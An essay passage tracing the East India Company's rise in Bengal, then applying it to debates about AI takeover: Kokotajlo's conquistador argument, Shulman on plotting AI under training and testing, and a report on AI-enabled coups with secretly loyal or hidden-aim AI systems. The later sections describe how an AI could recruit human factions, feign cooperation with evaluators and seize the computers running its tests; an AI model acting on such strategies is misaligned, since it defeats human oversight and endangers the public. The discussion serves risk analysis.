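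Dalrymple calls the grant "an act of involuntary privatisation", and Shah Alam had no army left to back a refusal. But *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative* points out that he controlled none of the three provinces, because Bengal and Bihar had been independent since the 1740s and the Marathas had occupied Orissa. He exchanged a right he could not use for a steady income, and he may well have thought it a good bargain. The Company stopped paying when he moved to Delhi under Maratha protection in the early 1770s.

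The peace with Avadh followed on 16 August. Under the terms printed in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*, Shuja got most of his country back, agreed to pay the Company 5 million rupees within thirteen months, and let it trade duty free throughout his territory. He would also pay the extra costs of any Company troops he needed, the same arrangement that had ruined Mir Jafar. He ceded Kora and part of Allahabad to the emperor. Clive and Carnac negotiated for the nawab of Bengal as well as for the Company, so the nawab no longer had his own foreign policy.

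For the next seven years Englishmen took the surplus while Reza Khan and his officials collected the revenue in the nawab's name. Clive liked this arrangement because the Company had few men who knew how to assess land, and because open rule might have provoked the other European powers or Parliament. In 1772, on the directors' orders, the new governor, Warren Hastings, dismissed Reza Khan and moved the treasury to Calcutta. The nawabs kept their title. Officials were still writing about the family's claims in 1870, and a record in Qatar Digital Library's *ABSTRACT OF LETTERS FROM INDIA 1870* denies that the family had any under Shah Alam's decree or the treaties.

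### How revenue paid for conquest

Before 1757 the Company shipped silver to Bengal to buy cloth. After 1765 it bought the cloth with Bengal's taxes and spent most of the rest of the revenue on soldiers. With more soldiers, it could more easily get landlords to pay, make neighbouring rulers buy protection or lose territory, and borrow more. All of this gave it more money to spend on soldiers.

Other Indian rulers were trying to do the same thing, and Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, gives two reasons why only the Company succeeded. First, its land yielded more revenue. Bengal yielded about £52 per square mile around 1795, while Mysore, the Company's strongest southern opponent, yielded about £14 in 1799. Second, the Company paid regular wages from a central treasury. Indian rulers often rewarded commanders with rights to collect taxes, so a long war left the ruler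 with less revenue and less control over his officers. The Company later made landlords' estates saleable and auctioned them if the owners fell behind on their taxes.

Roy finds that the three presidencies spent 81 per cent of their revenue on the military in 1796–97 and still had to borrow. About 90 per cent of the war finance came from lenders in India. Open quotes Roy's verdict that the Company came to rule "because many Indians wanted it to rule India". This fairly describes many bankers and merchants, but peasants and weavers bore most of the cost and had no say.

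Roy puts the Company's army at about 3,000 men at Plassey and 153,000 in 1808. Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company* puts its eventual size at over 250,000. These figures somewhat exaggerate the growth, because the Plassey figure covers one field force and the later ones cover the whole army. Sethi gives figures for Bengal alone, where the number of sepoys rose from 2,900 after Plassey to 50,000 "in a few years".

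Money mattered more as the Company's military lead shrank. In September 1780, at Pollilur near Madras, the army of Haidar Ali of Mysore and his son Tipu destroyed a Company force of nearly 4,000 men under Colonel William Baillie. Munro, who had won at Buxar, was only a few miles away with the main army but failed to reach him. Mysore had trained infantry, good artillery and rockets, so an Indian state had caught up militarily within about twenty-five years of Plassey. Dalrymple writes that the Company's position in India had never seemed so shaky. But Hastings could send money and fresh troops south from Bengal, which let the Company survive the loss of an army when few of its opponents could after 1765.

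### Did anyone plan it?

The directors wanted dividends, and wars cost money. Roy cites the historian P. J. Marshall's finding that, for at least thirty years after Plassey, mainstream British politicians condemned conquest as bad for a trading company. Roy also thinks the army grew more from fear of particular Indian powers than from any long-term plan.

The directors could not control their employees either. In January 1765 the Calcutta council received orders forbidding employees to accept large gifts from Indian rulers. A few weeks later the councillors put Najm ud-Daula on the throne and took about £140,000 in gifts from him and his ministers. Clive arrived that May to enforce the ban and did so, but he then set up a salt monopoly for senior employees, although the directors had told employees to leave that trade alone. The directors could dismiss people, but an employee might have made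 his fortune by the time news of his conduct reached London. The directors also complained about the cost of the wars but kept the gains, including the diwani.

Clive is the best candidate for someone who planned the conquest of Bengal, but only from 1758. In 1757 he and his colleagues seem to have wanted little more than a friendly nawab and their money. By April 1765, before the emperor had granted anything, he wrote that the English must become nawabs "in fact, if not in name". Yet he was in England when Vansittart deposed Mir Jafar and when the council went to war for its private trade, and without those two events there would have been no Buxar and probably no diwani. He also handed Avadh back when he could have kept it, and told the directors that going further would be absurd. The conquest was mostly the work of several groups of men who wanted money and found after each intervention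 that a larger one was possible.

### The famine of 1769–70

The one obvious aim of Bengal's new government was to raise revenue. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) quotes Alexander Dow, a former Company officer, who wrote in 1772 that employees always attended to raising the revenue, by means that were "ruinous to a people whom their arms had subdued". Dow was not a neutral witness, and the Company's political enemies used his book against it. The nawabs had also taxed heavily, but they spent much of the money in Bengal. The Company spent a large part of its revenue on cloth for export and sent almost no silver to Bengal in return.

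The harvest was poor in 1768, and in 1769 the rains failed over much of Bihar and Bengal. By 1770 rice cost on average about six times what it had in 1768. Smallpox killed many people whom hunger had weakened, including the nawab. In some districts between a third and a half of the dead were spinners and weavers, who grew no food.

Nobody counted how many people died in the famine of 1769-70. The Environment & Society Portal gives up to ten million deaths, a third of the population, and Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* gives about ten million. Dalrymple writes that a fifth of Bengal starved. The historian Rajat Datta argues for about 1.2 million deaths, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population, and the demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible. The high figure comes from Company officials who rarely left the towns and could not tell whether a village's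 people had died or moved away. It also fits badly with the estimate of 20 million inhabitants in 1765, because half of them would have died. The true number was probably well below ten million, but even 1.2 million deaths would be a catastrophe.

Historians also disagree about how much the Company was to blame for the famine. The Company did not cause the drought, and the southeast, where harvests were good, escaped the famine almost entirely. No Indian or European state of the time could easily have fed a region that size. *East India company, famine and ecological conditions in eighteenth century Bengal* argues that historians have neglected environmental causes, though it also cites an official count of twelve famines in Bengal between 1765 and 1858.

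However, the Company made the famine worse in ways it could have avoided. The council bought 120,000 maunds of rice, more than 4,000 tons, for its army. Some employees and their Indian agents cornered local grain supplies. The council considered cutting the land tax by about 7 per cent but instead, on Reza Khan's advice, raised it by 10 per cent for the next year. It helped pay for free rice in Murshidabad and a few other towns, but this fed thousands when millions were hungry. The division of government did further harm, because the English had the money, the nawab's officials knew the villages, and neither trusted the other. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a dissertation from the same research as Borah's account, argues that the Company's tax system damaged the economy and disrupted relief.

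Drought started the famine, but the Company alone decided to collect full taxes from the survivors. The most damaging evidence against it comes from Hastings, who reported in 1772 that the revenue collected in 1771 was higher than in 1768, although he believed a third of the people had died. He explained that officials had kept collections up by force.

### Parliament takes a hand

The Company still ran out of money. Its shareholders had expected a fortune from the diwani and pushed the annual dividend from 6 to 12.5 per cent. From 1767 the government took £400,000 a year as its share. Military costs in India kept rising. Employees in Bengal paid their private fortunes into the Company's treasury there in exchange for bills that the London office had to honour, and over £1 million of these came due while the Company's warehouses were full of unsold tea. Then a banking crisis in June 1772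 made it hard to borrow. Borah argues that the famine led to this crisis. The more common explanation starts with Alexander Fordyce, a London banker who had bet against the Company's shares and fled when he lost.

In the summer of 1772 the East India Company, the richest trading company in Britain, asked the government for a loan, and the government eventually lent it £1.4 million. In return, the Company had to accept the Regulating Act, which Parliament passed in 1773, sixteen years after Plassey. The act limited dividends until the Company repaid the loan and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India about revenue, war and government. It put Bengal under a governor-general, Hastings, and a council of four, with some authority over Madras and Bombay in matters of war and peace. It also set up a royal court in Calcutta and forbade senior officials to take gifts or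 trade for themselves.

A House of Commons committee had meanwhile been investigating how Clive got rich. In his defence he described Murshidabad after Plassey, with a great prince dependent on him and vaults of gold and jewels open to him alone, and said he stood "astonished at my own moderation". In May 1773 the House resolved that he had received £234,000 but declined to condemn him, and added that he had done the country "great and meritorious services". He died the next year, probably by suicide.

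An act of 1784 put a government board over the directors, and Parliament ended the Company's trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833. The Crown took over the Company's territories in 1858, after a large rebellion among its sepoys in 1857.

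## The Bengal case in arguments about AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, published his essay on the conquistadors in February 2020 in response to a view he had heard from other researchers, including Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. As he summarised it, nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, an AI would have to start with the power of a country like China, or else grow much faster than everyone else for a while. People who held this view thought such rapid growth unlikely because they expected many places to advance together. In one version, which Kokotajlo later called "the China argument", China can do far more than any single person and still cannot conquer the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than any person before it could.

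### The conquistador cases

Kokotajlo thought history had plenty of counterexamples. Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, in defiance of his superiors. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in Tenochtitlan, a capital of over 200,000 people. When a larger Spanish force came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs then drove him out, and he lost many of his men. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion, and came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

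Pizarro brought 168 soldiers to Peru in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war. He seized the Inca emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for some months, killed him and then ruled through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo writes that he had done so by 1513, but that date is too early, since his attack on Aden failed that year and he secured Hormuz only in 1515. Still, his enemies had gunpowder, sometimes more than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

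Kokotajlo concluded from these cases that a small force can occasionally take a large region quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place and is divided by infighting. Its technology and cunning need to be only slightly better than its victims'. He doubted that technology alone explained the victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He guessed that the Spanish and Portuguese also had experience of this kind of conquest, while their victims had none.

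An AI takeover might therefore not need miraculous inventions. Kokotajlo imagined one human faction beating another with the help of AI advisers, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers. This is close to what happened to Mir Jafar, whom he had not yet heard of. He acknowledged that he had worked from Wikipedia, and he stood by his conclusion after reading several history books.

In a talk that June, he described conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, uses them in the next battle and offers everyone a better "Schelling point" than rival claimants do. The term, from the economist Thomas Schelling, means the option people choose without consulting one another because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station. A courtier choosing between two claimants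 to a throne similarly tries to guess whom everyone else will obey, because backing the loser could get him killed.

This model fits Plassey well. Most of the conspirators waited to see who was winning, and once Clive had saluted Mir Jafar as nawab, the other officers and courtiers could see whom to obey.

### How Bengal joined the list

On the day the essay appeared, a commenter called quanticle proposed Clive as another example, citing Nick Robins's book *The Corporation that Changed the World*. Quanticle wrote that the Company sent Clive to Bengal to set up a modest trading outpost and stay out of local politics, but that he plotted with Mir Jafar anyway, and that Plassey brought the Company £2.5 million and the diwani. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't heard of the case.

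The comment is right that the Company's men in Bengal disobeyed London, which had told them to avoid wars with Indian rulers. But the Company had been trading there since the seventeenth century, and the Madras council sent Clive with warships and 2,400 soldiers to recapture Calcutta. The £2.5 million is twice what the treaty promised the Company itself. The emperor granted the diwani eight years after Plassey, following the much harder battle of Buxar.

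These corrections weaken the example somewhat, because Clive arrived with an army and his intrigue won the Company only a client ruler.

### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI risk, was the most persistent critic in the discussion. He argued that the Americas fell because of disease. Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Barnett's view, a society that loses most of its people to an epidemic has hardly any chain of command left, so its fall is weak evidence of what a small military advantage can do.

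Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had won without help from disease. He added that even if disease had cut the strength of the Aztecs and Incas by 90 per cent, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. Barnett thought this arithmetic misleading, because the power of a country in the middle of such a disaster falls by much more than its population. Kokotajlo later estimated that closer to half the population had died by the time of the conquests, and pointed out that Cortés had seized the emperor and found allies before smallpox arrived.

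Barnett's objection is strong for Peru but weaker for Mexico, though the final siege of Tenochtitlan came after the epidemic. It does not apply to Bengal, where the mass deaths came in 1769–70, after the Company already controlled the revenue. So a conquest of this kind does not need an epidemic.

A takeover may still need some disorder. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after his reading. The history of Bengal suggests he should have kept it. The Company lost badly there in the 1680s, when the Mughal empire was intact, and won only after the empire had broken up and a new nawab had made enemies of his bankers and generals. But Bengal was otherwise rich and fairly well governed, so the disorder need not be as drastic as a plague. Kokotajlo similarly argued that ordinary civil wars and rebellions also produce factions willing to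 side with an outsider.

Barnett also thought India was a poor example, because Europeans conquered it centuries after Cortés, with huge fleets and a large lead in technology. One reply in the thread was that the fleets were a result of successful conquest, and that the Company had won Plassey while heavily outnumbered. Kokotajlo guessed that the Company's technological lead over the nawab was smaller than the lead Cortés and Pizarro had.

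His guess was right. Siraj had plenty of cannon, many of them heavier than Clive's, while the Aztecs had no steel, horses or guns. The military historian Bret Devereaux, whom another commenter quoted, puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of the Old World and thinks a Roman legion could have done much the same damage. Kokotajlo replied, in effect, that the Spanish were far from invulnerable, because many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth and they were nearly wiped out several times. But if Devereaux is even roughly right, Mexico and Peru are poor evidence that a modest lead is enough, and Kokotajlo's argument must rest on Afonso and Bengal. The Company did have a considerable lead in drill and field artillery in 1757, but an opponent could copy both, as Mysore had done by 1780.

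Barnett was wrong about the fleets if he meant the Bengal campaign, since Watson's squadron carried fewer than 3,000 soldiers. He was closer to the truth about India as a whole, because the Company conquered most of it with a very large army. At Plassey, a small force gained a hold on one province, whose taxes then helped to pay for a large army.

### The four cases compared

The conquistador figures in this table are mostly Kokotajlo's.

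| | Cortés, Mexico | Pizarro, Peru | Afonso, Indian Ocean | The Company, Bengal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invaders | About 500, later about 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 | About 3,000 at Plassey, two-thirds of them sepoys |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals, then puppet rulers | Local forces in many battles | Bankers, and commanders who mostly stood still |
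| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | Epidemic before he arrived | No part in his success | No part in the conquest |
| Technological gap | Large | Large | Small, mostly in ships, armour and cannon | Modest, mostly in drill and light artillery |
| Bases and outside support | Almost none at first | Some reinforcements | The Portuguese crown and a chain of forts | Madras, a naval squadron and a Crown regiment |
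| Years to full control | 2 to take the capital | About 40 | About 7, for ports only | 8 to the revenue, 15 to open government |

Bengal supports Kokotajlo's conclusion that people can conquer a country while at odds with one another, since the Company's employees ignored their directors and their own governor. It offers little support for his conclusion that conquerors can succeed while knowing very little about the country, because Watts lived beside the nawab's court and knew its politics well enough to choose between two candidates for the throne.

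Experience explains Clive's success less neatly than Kokotajlo thought it explained the conquistadors'. The Company's officers had learned how to install a ruler in southern India, but the Jagat Seths had also helped to install one in Bengal in 1740. However, they had no experience of an ally that would stay afterwards and keep asking for more.

Clive also had more resources than the size of his army suggests. In *Anarchy in the East India Company*, his blog notes on Dalrymple's book, Goedecke asks why the French company lost to the English one when the French had pioneered the same methods. His first answer is British naval power, which kept the English supplied and the French short of supplies. The Company could also replace an army lost in Bengal with another from Madras, as it more or less did in 1756. Cortés, by contrast, had already needed most of his luck by the time he could replace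 any of his men.

A further difficulty is that the French company lost in India with the methods that worked for the East India Company, which had itself lost there seventy years earlier. Kokotajlo denied that he had cherry-picked his cases, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. When someone asked him about would-be conquistadors who had failed, he could think mainly of parties that had wandered about and starved. This defence does not cover Bengal, which quanticle chose because Clive had won.

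### Shulman and Patel

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel asked Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, how AI systems might take over. Shulman drew an analogy to the conquistadors, which he credited to an OpenAI employee. He said that small bands with better weapons could win local battles, which made them a Schelling point for everyone who resented the existing rulers. Locals made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the Aztecs, and the Spanish gradually subjugated them as well. He thought that human factions, each trying to look after itself, might similarly do much of the work of an AI takeover.

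Patel added India, where the Company allied with one kingdom against another and slowly spread across the subcontinent. His description fits the wars in the south and many later ones. In Bengal, however, the Company joined a faction inside a single court. This is arguably more worrying, because even a country with no hostile neighbours can have a discontented general.

Shulman then pointed out that an AI might need fewer allies than the conquistadors did if it could make each ally much more effective. Something like this happened at Plassey, where the Company brought a few thousand well-drilled troops and so needed most of its allies only to do nothing.

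Shulman also gave a reason to think an AI would have a harder time than any human plotter. Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. As long as people control the computers, a plotting AI has to keep producing work that its evaluators like, including, in his example, good plans for suppressing a robot rebellion. The evaluators can also stage tempting chances to betray them and adjust the model whenever it takes one. Revealing evidence of the plot would earn a model a higher rating, so training would push it towards confessing.

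Patel objected that communist spies had worked on the American atomic bomb and still did good research. Shulman replied that supervisors could not re-engineer the spies' brains each time the spies were a little more or less helpful.

Siraj could do nothing like this to Mir Jafar and had to accept his oath instead. If every conspirator had been under constant pressure to confess, the plot would probably have collapsed in May.

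Siraj kept Mir Jafar even though the plot was an open secret by early June, because he thought he needed every man. Constant testing of AI systems likewise protects people only if they act on what they find, which could be hard if they had come to depend on the system they suspected. Testing also stops working once an AI takes over the computers that run the tests. Shulman considered that a serious danger because computer security is much worse than physical security. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five.

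### A coup without supporters

Shulman thought an AI might need fewer human allies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that someone planning a coup might need none. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed only one leader, that leader could seize power without persuading anybody. The paper is mainly about human plotters, such as heads of state or the chiefs of AI companies, and it assumes AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

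The Company won Bengal through defection. It needed Mir Jafar to hold back his troops at Plassey and then to rule in a way the court would accept. This need for Indian partners was the main limit on what the Company could do in 1757. An AI that could replace both troops and officials could do without such partners, so the Bengal case would understate the danger.

The same technology could also protect a ruler. Siraj would have been much safer with an army that could not be disloyal. But the report describes how whoever builds military AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that it would pass every test and obey the government until the day of the coup. Such an army would behave much as Mir Jafar's division did at Plassey, without anyone having to approach its commander.

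The report also discusses plotters who unwittingly rely on AI systems with hidden aims. Their coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power from them. This scenario is the report's closest parallel to Bengal, where the Jagat Seths and Mir Jafar brought in the Company to overthrow a nawab and then could not get rid of it.

Human allies may matter longer than the coup report implies. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that several groups of AIs might compete for control, and that one might recruit humans to seize resources such as data centres before its rivals could. The English and French companies did something similar in southern India, where each backed Indian claimants partly to keep the other out. The two arguments are compatible, because an AI that has to act quickly might need human allies even if a more advanced and better-armed one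 could do without them.

Another recent essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, uses only Cortés and Pizarro as examples. It argues that if modest advantages in information and coordination were enough for Cortés, a superintelligence with far greater foresight could steer human institutions wherever it liked. That may be so, but Cortés also had soldiers from the first day, and it is not obvious how much foresight can make up for a lack of soldiers.

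### AI companies as the new East India Company

The political scientist Allison Stanger compares the Company with the firms that build AI, which she calls an "AI Raj". Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises her parallel between the Company's gradual colonisation of India and the rapid entry into American government of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led. In the excerpt in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj*, she traces the Company's growth from a limited trading charter to the collection of Bengal's taxes. While Kokotajlo was interested in how fast a small force can win, Stanger warns about a company slowly accumulating public functions, each of which looks tolerable when the company acquires it.

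*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on AI laboratories and mathematicians, contrasts this kind of comparison with one Henry Kissinger made in 2018, when he wondered whether "human history might go the way of the Incas". Kissinger compared AI to Spain and humanity to the people it conquered. The essay instead compares a company to an empire and a profession to a nation, and draws the lesson "not conquest but treaty". Bengal offers little support for that lesson, because Mir Jafar had a treaty and the payments it required did more to ruin him than any battle.

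Dalrymple himself made the comparison in The New York Times on 28 August 2026, in an essay reprinted in DT Next as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. He had written in 2019 that modern corporations, thankfully, do not have regiments. He now calls that "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age". Technology firms still have no standing armies, but Musk's satellite network carried much of Ukraine's military communications, and in 2022 Musk declined to extend it near Crimea based on his own judgement of the risks. Dalrymple also compares the chip maker Nvidia's market value, over $5 trillion, with Germany's annual output, but this comparison is weak because the two figures measure different things. His evidence of the Company's political influence is better. About 40 per cent of British members of Parliament owned Company shares, and the Company used its money to shape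 laws in its favour.

His main conclusion is that "States can master corporations". Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* presents this as a model for Congress, but the process was slow. Dalrymple counts eighty-five years from the Regulating Act to the Crown's takeover, along with a famine, a bankruptcy and a bloody uprising, and admits that by then the damage in India was done.

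Britain could control the Company because its directors lived in London, under British law, while its army was in India. The nawabs had no such power over it, and when Mir Qasim tried to enforce his own customs policy, he lost his throne. Dalrymple's lesson is reassuring about AI companies only where a government still has the kind of power over them that Parliament had over the Company. It is even less reassuring about an AI system that acts against its makers, because laws that deter a company's directors may not affect the system.

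Dalrymple does give modern examples of governments prevailing over companies. China cancelled the flotation of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020, two days before trading was due to start. In America, the Pentagon told the AI company Anthropic to allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the company sued. Dalrymple notes that this case compares awkwardly with 1773, because the American government was trying to remove restraints a corporation had placed on itself, whereas Parliament had stepped in to restrain a corporation's violence.
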